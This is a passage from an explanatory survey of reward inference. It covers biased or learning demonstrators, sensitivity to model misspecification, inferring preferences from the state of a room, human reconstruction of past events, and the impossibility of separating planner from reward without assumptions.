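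With enough data, every bias in the table except loss aversion had at least one strength at which the observer learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person. This is because a rational person may act the same way whatever their preferences are. In a driving example, a rational, far-sighted driver merges and stays in lane whether they like high speeds or low ones. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake on the right if they like speed and stays put if they don't. If the observer starts at even odds between the two preferences, watching the rational driver doesn't change those odds, but watching the short-sighted driver can reveal which preference they have. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases rational behaviour carries no information about the reward, while some irrational behaviour carries as much as any behaviour could.

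This comparison uses the most helpful strength of each bias. Many other strengths made inference worse, and there is no reason to expect real people to have the most helpful one. In the random problems, for instance, the best setting for the illusion of control was n = 0.1. A person with that setting treats a 90 per cent chance as about 55 per cent, which is closer to the opposite of the illusion.

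Two other findings from the same simulations probably matter more in practice. When the observer treated a biased person as noisily rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. This happens in the example of Ann's alarm clock, where an observer that starts at even odds ends up almost certain of the wrong answer. And an observer that assumed the right kind of bias, but had only a rough idea of its strength, still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

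### Where a model of mistakes could come from

A machine could learn a person's biases instead of having them written in by hand. Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this using a person's behaviour on many similar tasks, with separate steps for learning how the person plans and what the person wants. They concluded that this is hard without some prior knowledge of the bias. For example, Ann's snoozing fits both someone who wants breakfast but gives in to temptation and someone who wants to sleep. To distinguish the two, a learner needs to start with her actual preferences on at least a few tasks, or with some other assumption.

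Resource-rational models supply an assumption of this sort. They treat mistakes as the result of a sensible trade-off between choosing well and the effort of thinking. In a simple version, a person starts from a default, which is a probability q(a) of taking each option without any thought, and pays for moving away from it. They choose the probabilities P(a) that maximise

Σ P(a) r(a) − (1/λ) Σ P(a) log(P(a)/q(a))

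where the second term is the cost of thinking and a low λ makes thinking expensive. The solution is

P(a) ∝ q(a) exp(λ r(a))

which is the softmax formula with the default built in. Suppose Ann's default is to take the bus on 90 per cent of mornings, and that she does in fact take it on 90 per cent. Under the ordinary formula with λ = 1, she likes the bus better by 2.2 units. Under this one, she has no preference at all. If she took each vehicle half the time, the ordinary formula would call her indifferent, and this one would say that she prefers the tram by 2.2.

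The observer now needs to know Ann's default and how much effort thinking takes her, and can't infer either from her commutes alone. The ordinary softmax formula isn't itself a model of limited thinking, although researchers often use it as one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a person who followed it perfectly would need a perfect estimate of what every option is worth.

### People who are still learning

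Abdel Sadek and colleagues study mistakes that go away with experience, like those of the viewer who hasn't yet discovered thrillers. They prove what an observer can learn from such a person under two alternative assumptions, both about what the person achieves over T choices.

The weaker assumption concerns regret, the value lost by not choosing the best option. It requires the person's total regret to grow more slowly than the number of choices, T, so that the average loss per choice shrinks towards zero, and it places no other condition on how they explore. An observer can then do well by treating the person's last choice as the best option. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the person faces the same choice every time, this rule's total regret is at most 1 more than the person's own. Suppose Ann loses a total of 20 units over her first 400 commutes while she finds out which route suits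 her. An assistant that always books the route she took the day before loses at most 21.

Such an assistant copies Ann and infers almost nothing, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that in general nobody can do much better. A person with no regret, like someone who never makes a mistake, may never show how the other options compare with their favourite.

Under the stronger assumption, the person chooses by the softmax formula at every step, using their current estimates of what the options are worth. Those estimates approach the truth. The observer counts how often the person has taken each option, and the logarithms of those frequencies, divided by λ, give the rewards up to a constant. Early mistakes distort the counts but matter less and less. If the total error in the person's estimates grows as √T, so does the total error in the observer's, apart from a logarithmic factor, and the observer's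 average error shrinks towards zero.

The guarantee applies only after the person has tried every option at least once, and it weakens when they choose some option very rarely. Under the softmax formula, the viewer would always go back to a documentary now and then. A real viewer who has settled on thrillers may never watch another documentary, and the counts would then be little help in estimating how much they dislike documentaries.

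### Many demonstrators, none of them good

Suppose twenty people walk across the same town, and each knows a different short cut. Nineteen of them will walk past any given short cut. A maximum entropy model fitted to the pooled data gives high rewards to what people do often, so its rewards imply that people don't care for short cuts. Adding data from more walkers of the same kind doesn't change this result.

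Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, don't model noise. Instead, somebody has to specify an upper limit ε on each demonstrator's regret. The method keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. Adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but never enlarge it.

Kim and colleagues prove two guarantees, both of which require that the declared limits don't exclude the true reward function. The first is that the remaining reward functions are nearly right if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and has a small limit. The second needs no good demonstrator, but it requires every seriously wrong reward function to violate some demonstrator's limit, and that limit to be close to the demonstrator's true regret.

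They tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that act as shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one portal. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the inferred reward, so zero is perfect. The method scored 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with twenty, while a maximum entropy method went from 0.564 to 0.550. They also trained a small language model to score answers to arithmetic problems, using five demonstrators who could each operate only one of five calculating tools. The trained scorer ranked a perfect answer above a slightly flawed one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The maximum entropy version did so 32 per cent of the time on average, which is worse than chance.

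The method's weak point is its reliance on the limits ε. If they are too tight, the method rejects the true reward function. If they are too loose, it keeps reward functions under which good behaviour scores barely higher than bad. As with Ng and Russell's inequalities, a reward that is the same everywhere always survives. Kim and colleagues avoid selecting it by choosing the surviving reward function under which the demonstrators most outperform a policy known to be poor. When nobody knows the limits, they suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results. The method therefore replaces an assumption about how people make mistakes with one about how much reward those mistakes lose. The second is often easier to judge, for example when a teacher has marked the demonstrators' earlier work.

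### How wrong a model can be

Every method so far works if its assumptions hold, and for real people they never hold exactly. The mismatch between the assumed behavioural model and the way a person really chooses is called misspecification. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, define what it would take for an inference to survive it. Let f be the model the observer assumes and g the one the person really follows, each of which turns a reward function into a policy. Then f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

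1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
3. Every policy that g can produce, f can produce too.
4. f and g are not the same model.

The first condition is the main one. When a person with reward function R₂ behaves as g dictates and the observer explains that behaviour by R₁, R₁ must be close to R₂. The second requires f to work when it is correct, which rules out models that succeed only by luck. The third ensures that the observer never sees behaviour that is impossible under its model, and the last only ensures that the model is in fact misspecified.

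The distance between reward functions ranges from 0 to 1 and is the one Skalse and Abate use in their work on identifiability. It is 0 if two functions rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are nearly unrelated.

Suppose the assumed model of behaviour, f, determines the ranking of policies when it is correct, as Boltzmann rationality does. Then f tolerates an error if and only if the real person behaves exactly as f predicts for some reward function at most ε away from their true one. It therefore tolerates any degree of irrationality that affects behaviour in the same way as a small change in preferences.

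That condition is hard to check, but an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), has a simpler result for when the observer finds the right optimal policies. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality and the person takes every action at least occasionally, the observer succeeds exactly when the person's most frequent action in each situation is also the best one. Random noise can therefore represent many kinds of mistake, but not Ann's use of the snooze button. If the observer needs the ranking of all policies, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy can be wrong only about the value of λ. An observer who assumes that people choose optimally can't be wrong about how they choose at all.

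### Why a very small error can be enough

A nearly correct model of human behaviour can still produce a very wrong reward function. Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper proves this for any model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward function. However small the difference between real and predicted behaviour, the inferred reward function may rank policies in almost the opposite order from the true one.

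The simplest case is a preference that barely affects behaviour. If the bus is 0.01 units better for Ann than the tram and λ = 1, she takes it on 50.25 per cent of mornings, and if it is 0.01 units worse, on 49.75 per cent. An error of half a percentage point therefore reverses the conclusion. Ann would lose almost nothing from this mistake, but the distance measure does not show this, because it measures the loss relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. However, the inferred difference depends on λ. If Ann chooses very carelessly, with λ = 0.001, the same 50.25 per cent means that the bus is 10 units better. Excluding tiny reward functions does not help, because potential shaping can make any reward function large without changing what anyone does.

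A wrong discount factor causes trouble in a different way. Huge offsetting rewards at successive steps cancel only at the person's own discount factor, so even a slightly wrong value can let them outweigh everything else. Skalse and Abate prove that, in any environment where actions make some difference to what happens next, none of the three standard models is ε-robust for any ε below 0.5 if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount. In 2023 they had presumed that nearly correct values would give similar policies.

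They prove the same about wrong transition probabilities and illustrate it with a slippery grid. On ice, someone who tries to step right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each of these moves, while another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one, and both reverse the signs for moves to the left. On ice, a step to the right is worth 1 on average under both functions, so people with either one behave alike. On dry ground only the straight moves happen, and the two functions are opposites. An observer who wrongly believes the ground is dry sees the same behaviour from both people and infers the same reward function for both. No reward function can be closer than 0.5 to both opposites, which explains the threshold in the theorems.

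### When a better model does improve the inference

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they first prove a negative result. When actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, then for any set of recorded actions there is a person who fits the model almost exactly and is likelier to take those actions than any others, yet the observer is badly wrong about that person's reward. Their proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities only at the recorded actions. Someone who favours an angle of 31.4 degrees but avoids 31.3 and 31.5 is possible, but an observer is unlikely to meet them.

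Their main theorem excludes such people. It describes a reward function by a list of parameters θ, such as the weights on waiting and walking, and measures the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. Then

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × expected divergence

where the divergence is between the person's real choice probabilities and the model's, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The number c measures how sharply the probability of an action responds to the parameters. It has to be positive for both the model and the person, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, raising the reward for chocolate must never make someone who already prefers chocolate switch to vanilla.

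Suppose the bus is worth 1.05 units more to Ann than the tram. With λ = 1 the model predicts that she takes it on 74 per cent of mornings, but a little habit raises the true figure to 80 per cent. The observer infers a gap of 1.39, which is 0.34 too large. The divergence is about 0.01. If all the probabilities stay between 10 and 90 per cent, c is 0.09, and the theorem limits the typical error to about 0.47. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error. If probabilities can reach 99 per cent, c falls to about 0.01 and the bound on the typical error rises to 1.4, because someone who nearly always does the same thing reveals little about how strongly they prefer it.

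If the model predicts that Ann will get up with her alarm on nine mornings in ten and she does so on one, the divergence is about 1.8, and the theorem's bound is too loose to be informative. But the limit on the error falls as the model improves, so work on the model is still useful. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in grid worlds and in a spacecraft-landing game, with both simulated biases and data from real people. In these experiments, small errors in the model didn't produce large errors in the reward.

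Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases, and that nobody has established when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it fails, though many of the natural biases they tried satisfied it. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, since two reward functions with very similar parameters can rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues concede a similar point. They measured parameters because some environments magnify any small disagreement between the true and inferred rewards, so no bound on performance could hold in every environment.

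The two sets of results differ mainly because Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward function. Skalse and Abate's theorems about discount factors and transition probabilities rely on pairs of reward functions that can't be told apart from behaviour, and Hong and colleagues assume that no such pairs exist. The definitions of success also differ. Skalse and Abate require success for every reward function the observer allows, so a single counterexample, however strange, is enough for failure, while Hong and colleagues' bound is an average over the data a person is likely to produce.

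An observer can move from the first situation towards the second by considering fewer reward functions. Suppose Ann wants to stay on good terms with her boss and rides the bus on 86 per cent of mornings because it is more often on time. If the observer allows only rewards for good terms, her behaviour implies that 0.2 × β × x = 1.8, where β is her discount factor and x is what a day on good terms is worth to her. With the correct β of 0.9, x is 10. With a β of 0.89, x is 10.1, an error of only about 1 per cent, because the observer has ruled out the huge offsetting rewards that caused the large error before. But Skalse and Abate warn that the true reward function must be among those the observer still considers. If Ann rides the bus simply because she likes buses, the correct x is 0, but the observer will still infer 10, even with the correct β.

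## Reading preferences from the state of the environment

An assistant that has never watched Ann travel could infer from the bus pass on her hall table that she prefers the bus, unless her employer gives a pass to all its staff.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues turned this kind of inference into a method of reward learning in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). They start from the fact that a robot usually begins work in a place where people have been acting for some time and have already arranged many things to suit themselves. Jeon and colleagues give the example of shoes lined up at an entrance, which somebody made an effort to arrange.

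The state of the environment is most useful as evidence of preferences that people forget to mention. In Shah and colleagues' main example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door and doesn't think to tell it not to break the vase on the way. She has had chances to break the vase herself and it is still unbroken, so the robot can infer that she probably wants it to stay that way.

### How much an unbroken vase reveals

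Suppose Alice has crossed the room once, on a path that runs past the vase. A careless walker would leave the vase intact half the time, and a careful one 95 per cent of the time. If the robot starts at even odds between the two, then

P(careful | intact) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.655

An intact vase is weak evidence that Alice is careful, because careless people are often lucky. A broken vase would be stronger evidence that she is careless, since it would lower the probability that she is careful to 0.05/0.55, or 0.09. An intact vase becomes stronger evidence the more times Alice crosses the room. If the risk is the same each time, the vase survives five crossings with probability 0.5⁵, or 0.03, if she is careless and 0.95⁵, or 0.77, if she is careful. If it is still intact after five crossings, the robot can be 96 per cent sure that she is careful.

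If the vase stands in a corner that Alice never goes near, both kinds of walker leave it intact, so the odds stay even however long the vase has been there.

### Summing over possible pasts

The robot sees only the room as it is now, so it has to consider every way the room could have got there. Let s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, sₙ be a possible past, a chain of states and actions that ends in the observed state sₙ. The reward of a state is a weighted sum of its features, such as the number of broken vases, and θ lists the weights. The probability of the observed state is then

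P(sₙ | θ) = Σ P(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × … × π(aₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁) P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)

where the sum runs over all pasts that end in sₙ. P(s₁) is the probability of the starting state, and π is the policy of a Boltzmann-rational person with weights θ, which the robot computes from the soft Bellman equation.

The robot adjusts θ to make the observed state more probable. If it knew the past, it could use the maximum causal entropy gradient, which is roughly the features of that past minus the features the model expects. Since it doesn't, it computes this gradient for every possible past and averages them, weighting each by

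P(past | sₙ, θ)

or the probability of that past given the observed state and the current weights. It then recomputes the policy and repeats. On a small grid the robot can calculate the sum exactly, by building up the totals for long pasts from those for shorter ones.

In a case with one decision, Alice can walk straight through the vase or take a detour. The detour lowers her reward by 1 unit, and a broken vase lowers it by w. With λ = 1 she takes the detour with probability 1/(1 + exp(1 − w)), which is 0.5 at w = 1 (the careless walker from before) and 0.95 at w = 4 (the careful one). If the robot starts at w = 1, the probability of a broken vase under its model is 50 per cent. The robot sees that the vase is intact, so it raises w. At w = 1.5 the probability is still 38 per cent, so it raises w again. Without a prior, w would keep rising forever, because no finite w brings this probability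 to zero. Shah and colleagues add a bell-shaped prior over the weights, which makes extreme values implausible. The robot's estimate of how much Alice cares about the vase therefore depends partly on that prior.

### Tests in five small worlds

Shah and colleagues built five grid worlds in which the robot's instructions left something out. The robot added the weights it had inferred to the ones in its instructions, and the researchers tuned the balance between them. They compared this robot with three others. One followed only its instructions. Another also paid a penalty for any change to the features of the scene. A third was penalized whenever it made other states harder to reach than if it had done nothing.

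| World | Instructions only | Penalty for any change | Penalty for lost options | Simulating the past |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vase near Alice's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Moving toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, instructions complete | Succeeds | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Succeeds |
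| Batteries, instructions incomplete | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's path | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

The toy train runs round a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot that avoided all change stepped on it at once, because a broken train stays still and so causes no further change. The robot that simulated the past inferred that Alice wanted the train unbroken. It gave no weight to the train's position, because the position didn't help to explain what the robot saw.

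In the apple world, the robot was given no instructions. The basket had gone from holding no apples to holding two, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted apples in it and started picking. Shah and colleagues are unsure whether this behaviour is desirable, since a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one it was given.

In the battery world, the train stops unless someone supplies a fresh battery. Alice had used one of her two batteries, and the train was running. Both penalties discouraged the robot from using the second battery. The robot that simulated the past inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running, so it delivered the battery. It also wrongly inferred that she disliked having batteries around, because putting a battery in the train both keeps it running and leaves one fewer battery. The mistake did no harm here, but a robot with the same weights and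 access to a bin might throw batteries away.

The robot failed in the room where the vase stood far from any sensible route between Alice's start and her goal. As in the calculation above, the vase's survival was no evidence about her preferences, so the robot gave the vase almost no weight and walked over it.

### When the assumed past is wrong

In those tests the robot knew where Alice had started. Shah and colleagues repeated them with a robot that considered every starting state equally likely, and it succeeded in all five worlds. It spared the far-away vase because Alice's shortest route would have gone through the vase if she had started at the purple door. Suppose there is an even chance that she passed the vase. A careless walker then leaves it intact 75 per cent of the time and a careful one 97.5 per cent, which puts the probability that she is careful at 0.565. That can be enough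 to make a short detour worthwhile, but if the robot learned that Alice had started in the far corner, it would have no reason to go round the vase.

The robot made another error because it knew the starting state. Most of Alice's possible routes to her door crossed a carpet, so the robot inferred that she slightly liked carpets. It no longer inferred this when it considered more starting points.

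The robot also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little, because one or two steps could serve many goals. If it assumes too long a time, it still learns what to leave alone but underrates the tasks she cares about. For example, if she had picked only two apples in 100 steps, she couldn't want apples very much. In these worlds, a robot that assumed the wrong duration did, at worst, about as well as it would have by following its instructions alone. Shah and colleagues warn that this may not hold in real homes, where people make long plans and a robot may see the result of only part of a plan.

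The remaining assumptions concern the world itself. The robot has to know how things behave when nobody touches them, or it can't tell what people have caused. If it didn't know that wind moves leaves, it might conclude that Ann likes them piled against her fence. It can't learn such facts from one look at a scene. It also needs a list of features, which the researchers wrote by hand. If the list doesn't include vases, the robot can't infer that anyone cares about them.

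People also want things that nobody arranged. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there in spite of human action. A robot that looks for the results of human effort would therefore not infer that anyone wants it.

*Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), a later paper on the method, describes two more difficulties. The first is that several people usually shape a place at once, and each limits what the others can do. If Ann's flatmate clears the kitchen counter every night, a robot that assumes Ann lives alone will infer that she likes bare counters. The second is that people leave things undone. Bob's room may be messy because he is too busy to clean it. If cleaning would take an hour that is worth 3 units to him, and a clean room is worth 2, he leaves the mess. A robot with time to spare should clean the room,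 but it won't if it infers that he prefers the mess.

Even when every assumption holds, the method favours the status quo. The robot assumes that Alice has been getting what she wants, so it usually assigns the highest reward to the current state and therefore tends to do nothing. Any instruction to change something then conflicts with the inferred reward. The robot could settle the conflict by adding the inferred reward weights to those from the instruction, but Shah and colleagues suggest that it might be better to tell Alice about the conflict and ask her what to do.

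### From grids to simulated bodies

It is impossible to list every possible past of a real room, or even of a simulated body with joints that move continuously, so Lindner and colleagues sample pasts instead. Their method, Deep RLSP (for "reward learning by simulating the past"), starts from the observed state. One neural network predicts which action led to that state, and another predicts the state before that action. After a few steps back, the method simulates forwards using the policy that suits its current estimate of the reward. The gradient used to update that estimate is the average features of the backward paths minus those of the forward paths.

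Suppose the current estimate is that the user wants the vase broken. The backward paths start from an intact vase, so the vase is intact throughout. On the forward paths, the simulated user breaks it. This difference lowers the estimated reward for a broken vase, and the process repeats until the forward and backward paths match.

Another network learns the features, using random movements in most of the tests. It has to learn them separately because a single state contains too little information to learn the features and the reward together. A network trained to learn both from one state would probably give a reward of 1 to that state and 0 to all others.

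Lindner and colleagues took snapshots of a policy already trained on the true reward, then tried to recover the behaviour from them. Averaged over three runs, these are the scores from a single snapshot:

| Task | Policy that knew the reward | Deep RLSP | Matching the snapshot's features | Imitation learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balance a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah runs forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 | −288 |
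| Cheetah runs backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 | −335 |
| Hopper, run ends if it falls | 3,274 | 68 | 99 | 991 |
| Hopper, penalty if it falls | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 | 990 |

The imitation method also received the action taken and the state that followed. The feature-matching method doesn't simulate any past and only rewards states that resemble the snapshot, yet it beat Deep RLSP on every task except the pendulum. Unlike a tidy room, the snapshots contain a record of movement. They include the speed of each joint, so a single snapshot may be enough to show that the cheetah is running and in which direction.

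Simulating the past helped more with unusual skills. From one snapshot of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP learned to balance and move slowly forwards, although it sometimes fell. Feature matching produced nothing similar. A leap was harder to recover, and Deep RLSP came close only with 50 snapshots. These skills have no true reward to score against, so the researchers judged them by watching videos. The networks that simulate the past were hard to train, and errors built up so quickly that the researchers went back at most ten steps, whereas an object such as a vase on a shelf may have a past of several years.

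### How people read traces

People make similar inferences with little effort. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022), in *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, showed 40 people plans of rooms with up to three doors, three possible goals and one small pile of cookie crumbs. Participants rated how likely it was that the person who dropped the crumbs had come from each door and had been heading for each goal. The researchers' model, like Shah and colleagues' method, sums over possible pasts:

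P(door, goal | crumbs) ∝ P(door, goal) × Σ P(crumbs | path) × P(path | door, goal)

The person is more likely to take efficient paths and is equally likely to drop the crumbs at any point along the way. A path of n steps that passes through the pile therefore has a 1/n chance of producing it, and any other path has no chance. Suppose a room has one door, and each of two goals has only one efficient path, which passes through the crumbs. If the path to goal A takes 6 steps and the path to goal B takes 12, goal A is twice as likely as goal B.

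The model's predictions correlated at 0.94 with the participants' average judgments. A statistical model that used only surface cues, such as the distance from the crumbs to each goal, reached 0.49. In another experiment, 160 people also saw which doors or goals the person had chosen on nine earlier visits, and the correlation was 0.91. Another 40 people drew the path they thought the person had taken. The doors and goals in their drawings correlated at 0.89 with the first group's ratings, which suggests that people reconstruct what happened. The researchers had told the first group that the person walked directly from a door to one of the goals. People looking at a real room have to make such assumptions themselves, and these experiments don't test whether they make the right ones.

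Summing over possible pasts by trial and error is slow, because most simulated paths never reach the observed state. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) report that earlier work needed more than 300,000 paths per goal on a grid of 49 squares. They studied snapshots of someone in the middle of a task and, like Lindner and colleagues, simulated backwards from what the observer sees. They borrowed the technique from computer graphics, where programs trace light from the camera back to its source. With this method, ten paths per goal gave comparable results, few enough for a human mind to manage. In three studies, the method's predictions also matched people's judgments on harder problems, such as those where a figure must fetch a key before it can reach a gem.

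People also have to decide whether anyone was involved in producing a scene at all. Newman, Keil and colleagues (2010) found in *Early understandings of the link between agents and order* that sensitivity to agents' ability to create order emerges early in development. In the preregistered experiment of *Entropy, order and agency*, adults inferred an agent from an orderly scene only when the setting offered no physical explanation for the order. A household robot would need the same knowledge of physical causes to avoid attributing to Ann something the wind did.

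In a review of this research, Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024) describe how children can look at a dresser with some drawers open and infer whether someone was searching or playing, and whether the searcher knew where to look. They also point out that people expect others to make such inferences and arrange objects accordingly. People leave a coat on a chair to show that the seat is taken. The novels on display in Ann's living room may be the ones she enjoys or the ones she wants guests to see. This ambiguity doesn't arise in Shah and colleagues' simulations, because Alice has no guests.

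### Kitchens and living rooms

*Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (Ramachandruni and Chernova, 2025) tests how well systems for household robots can infer preferences from people's arrangements of objects. Seventy-two online workers each organised six sets of objects in one pictured setting, such as a pantry or a fridge, which gave 432 arrangements. The systems then had to finish a partly arranged scene as that person would have. The best system put 59 per cent of objects in the right place. It used a language model to summarise the person's five other arrangements and combined the summary with the current scene. A system that used one earlier arrangement got 44 per cent, and one that used only the current scene got 37 per cent. The systems also differ in design, so these gaps don't measure exactly how much each kind of evidence helps. A perfect score may be impossible,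 since the same person sometimes put the same object in different places.

Human judges also found some of these preferences hard to infer. Ramachandruni and Chernova asked 108 raters to study a person's arrangements and choose which of four systems' predictions, if any, perfectly matched that person's preferences. For identical shelves laid out in rows and columns, raters chose none of the predictions in 27 per cent of responses. Some of those who chose none added that they couldn't tell what the person's preferences were.

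A robot can't fill in a person's unknown preferences by assuming that everyone has the same ones. Fashae, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, had 63 people arrange the same objects in a kitchen and a living room. For each pair of people, they divided the number of placements both had made by the number of different placements either had made. The average was 0.27, which means two people put only about four objects in ten in the same place. Agreement was higher in the kitchen (0.33) than in the living room (0.22).

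Fashae and colleagues attribute these differences to the weight people give four considerations: what fits the space, what is handy for daily routines, which objects belong together and where most people would expect to find things. In four selected cases, a planner that used each person's weights matched between 40 and 90 per cent of that person's placements. It did worst for a participant who weighted all four considerations equally. The weights came from a questionnaire, so this result shows how well a robot could do by asking people, not whether it could infer the weights from the rooms.

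Better data would have to be collected in people's homes over weeks or months, which *When to Personalize Household Object Search* (2026) describes as invasive and hard to scale. Some researchers therefore use invented residents. In *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, Collin and Ayub (2026) had a language model play 30 users with ten organising styles, from strict sorting by category to clutter.

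Most earlier systems assume that whatever is already in a room is in its proper place. A robot that finds a mug on the worktop will then conclude that mugs belong there. Collin and Ayub tested this assumption by putting deliberate errors into some of their scenes, and existing systems struggled with them. Collin and Ayub's own system, which consults a language model only when it is unsure, did better. But they knew which placements were errors because they had made them. In an ordinary kitchen, a mug that the owner forgot to put away looks the same as one that the owner likes to keep by the kettle.

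## Why behaviour and simplicity cannot settle preferences when rationality is unknown

A robot needs some idea of how forgetful the owner is to tell whether a mug by the kettle was forgotten there or belongs there. The methods described so far all start from an assumption like this about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could infer without such an assumption if it had perfect data and favoured simple explanations.

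The observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy π, so it can already predict what the person would do in every possible situation, and watching for longer would add nothing. Its remaining task is to split π into a planner p and a reward function R such that p(R) = π. Any pair that satisfies this equation is compatible with the policy.

### Every reward function fits

For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it is given.

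Suppose someone claims that Ann loves trams and wants to be late for work. Her bus rides fit this claim if her planner takes the bus regardless of what she wants. The observer can also rule out few planners, because a planner is compatible with Ann's policy if it produces that policy for at least one reward function.

Seeing Ann's choice can leave the observer knowing no more about her preferences than before. Suppose there are three possible reward functions (Ann prefers the bus, prefers the tram or doesn't care) and two policies (bus or tram). A planner assigns a policy to each reward function, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 planners and 8 × 3 = 24 pairs of a planner and a reward function. Ann takes the bus in 12 of these pairs, four for each reward function. If the observer considers all 24 pairs equally likely and then learns that Ann takes the bus, it still gives each reward function a probability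 of one third.

### What this ignorance can cost

An assistant that doesn't know Ann's reward function could still look for a policy that is reasonably good under every candidate reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it can't do very well, using a theorem from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017). That paper is about agents that see a possibly corrupted version of their reward. Here, Ann's imperfect policy takes the place of the corrupted signal.

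Let Reg(π, R) be the regret of a policy π when the reward function is R. The theorem states that, for any π,

max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R)

so the worst case for any policy is at least half as bad as the worst case for the worst policy.

The proof relies on −R being possible whenever R is. Let M and m be the highest and lowest values any policy can achieve under R, and let V be the value the assistant's policy achieves under R. The assistant's regret is M − V under R and V − m under −R. These add up to M − m, so at least one is at least (M − m)/2. Choosing the R with the largest M − m gives the theorem.

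For example, suppose the vehicle Ann prefers is worth 1 to her and the other is worth −1. If the assistant always books the bus, she loses either 0 or 2 a day. If it tosses a coin, she loses an average of 1 a day whichever she prefers, half the worst-case loss from always booking the bus. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives a similar example with two states, in which an agent that doesn't know which state is valuable can do no better than alternate between them.

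An assistant with some reason to think Ann likes buses would do better on average by booking the bus. But this reason has to come from somewhere other than her behaviour.

### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

Scientists often face many hypotheses that fit the same data, and Occam's razor is the principle that they should prefer the simplest. The most general way to make simplicity precise is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. A string of a million 1s has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

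The standard prior based on this measure halves a program's probability for every extra bit, so a program ten bits longer than another starts out about a thousand times less likely (Ruffini, 2025, *The Algorithmic Regulator*). Armstrong and Mindermann apply the measure to programs that output both a planner and a reward function. If the program for the sensible pair were much shorter than all the others, the observer could find that pair without knowing anything about human psychology.

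### Five explanations of a bus ride

Suppose a quiet tram ride is worth 0.8 to Ann, a crowded bus 0.3 and a late arrival −0.5. The trams are running, but she believes they are on strike and that going to the tram stop would make her late, so she takes the bus. This is the sensible explanation in the table, and the other four fit her behaviour equally well.

| Explanation | What Ann wants | How she chooses | What an assistant would do for her |
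| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensible: (p, R) | Quiet tram 0.8, bus 0.3, late −0.5 | Assumes a strike and takes the option that looks best | Send her to the tram |
| Indifferent: (p_π, 0) | Nothing, since every reward is 0 | Takes the bus whatever the rewards are | Anything at all |
| Greedy: (p_g, R_π) | 1 for taking the bus, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Keep her on the bus |
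| Anti-greedy: (−p_g, −R_π) | −1 for taking the bus, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Keep her off the bus |
| Reversed: (−p, −R) | Quiet tram −0.8, bus −0.3, late 0.5 | Assumes a strike and takes the option that looks worst | Make her late |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy pairs degenerate. For any policy π, the reward function R_π gives 1 for doing what the policy does in a given situation and 0 for anything else.

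They define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). Reversing both parts of a pair therefore changes nothing about the behaviour:

−p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

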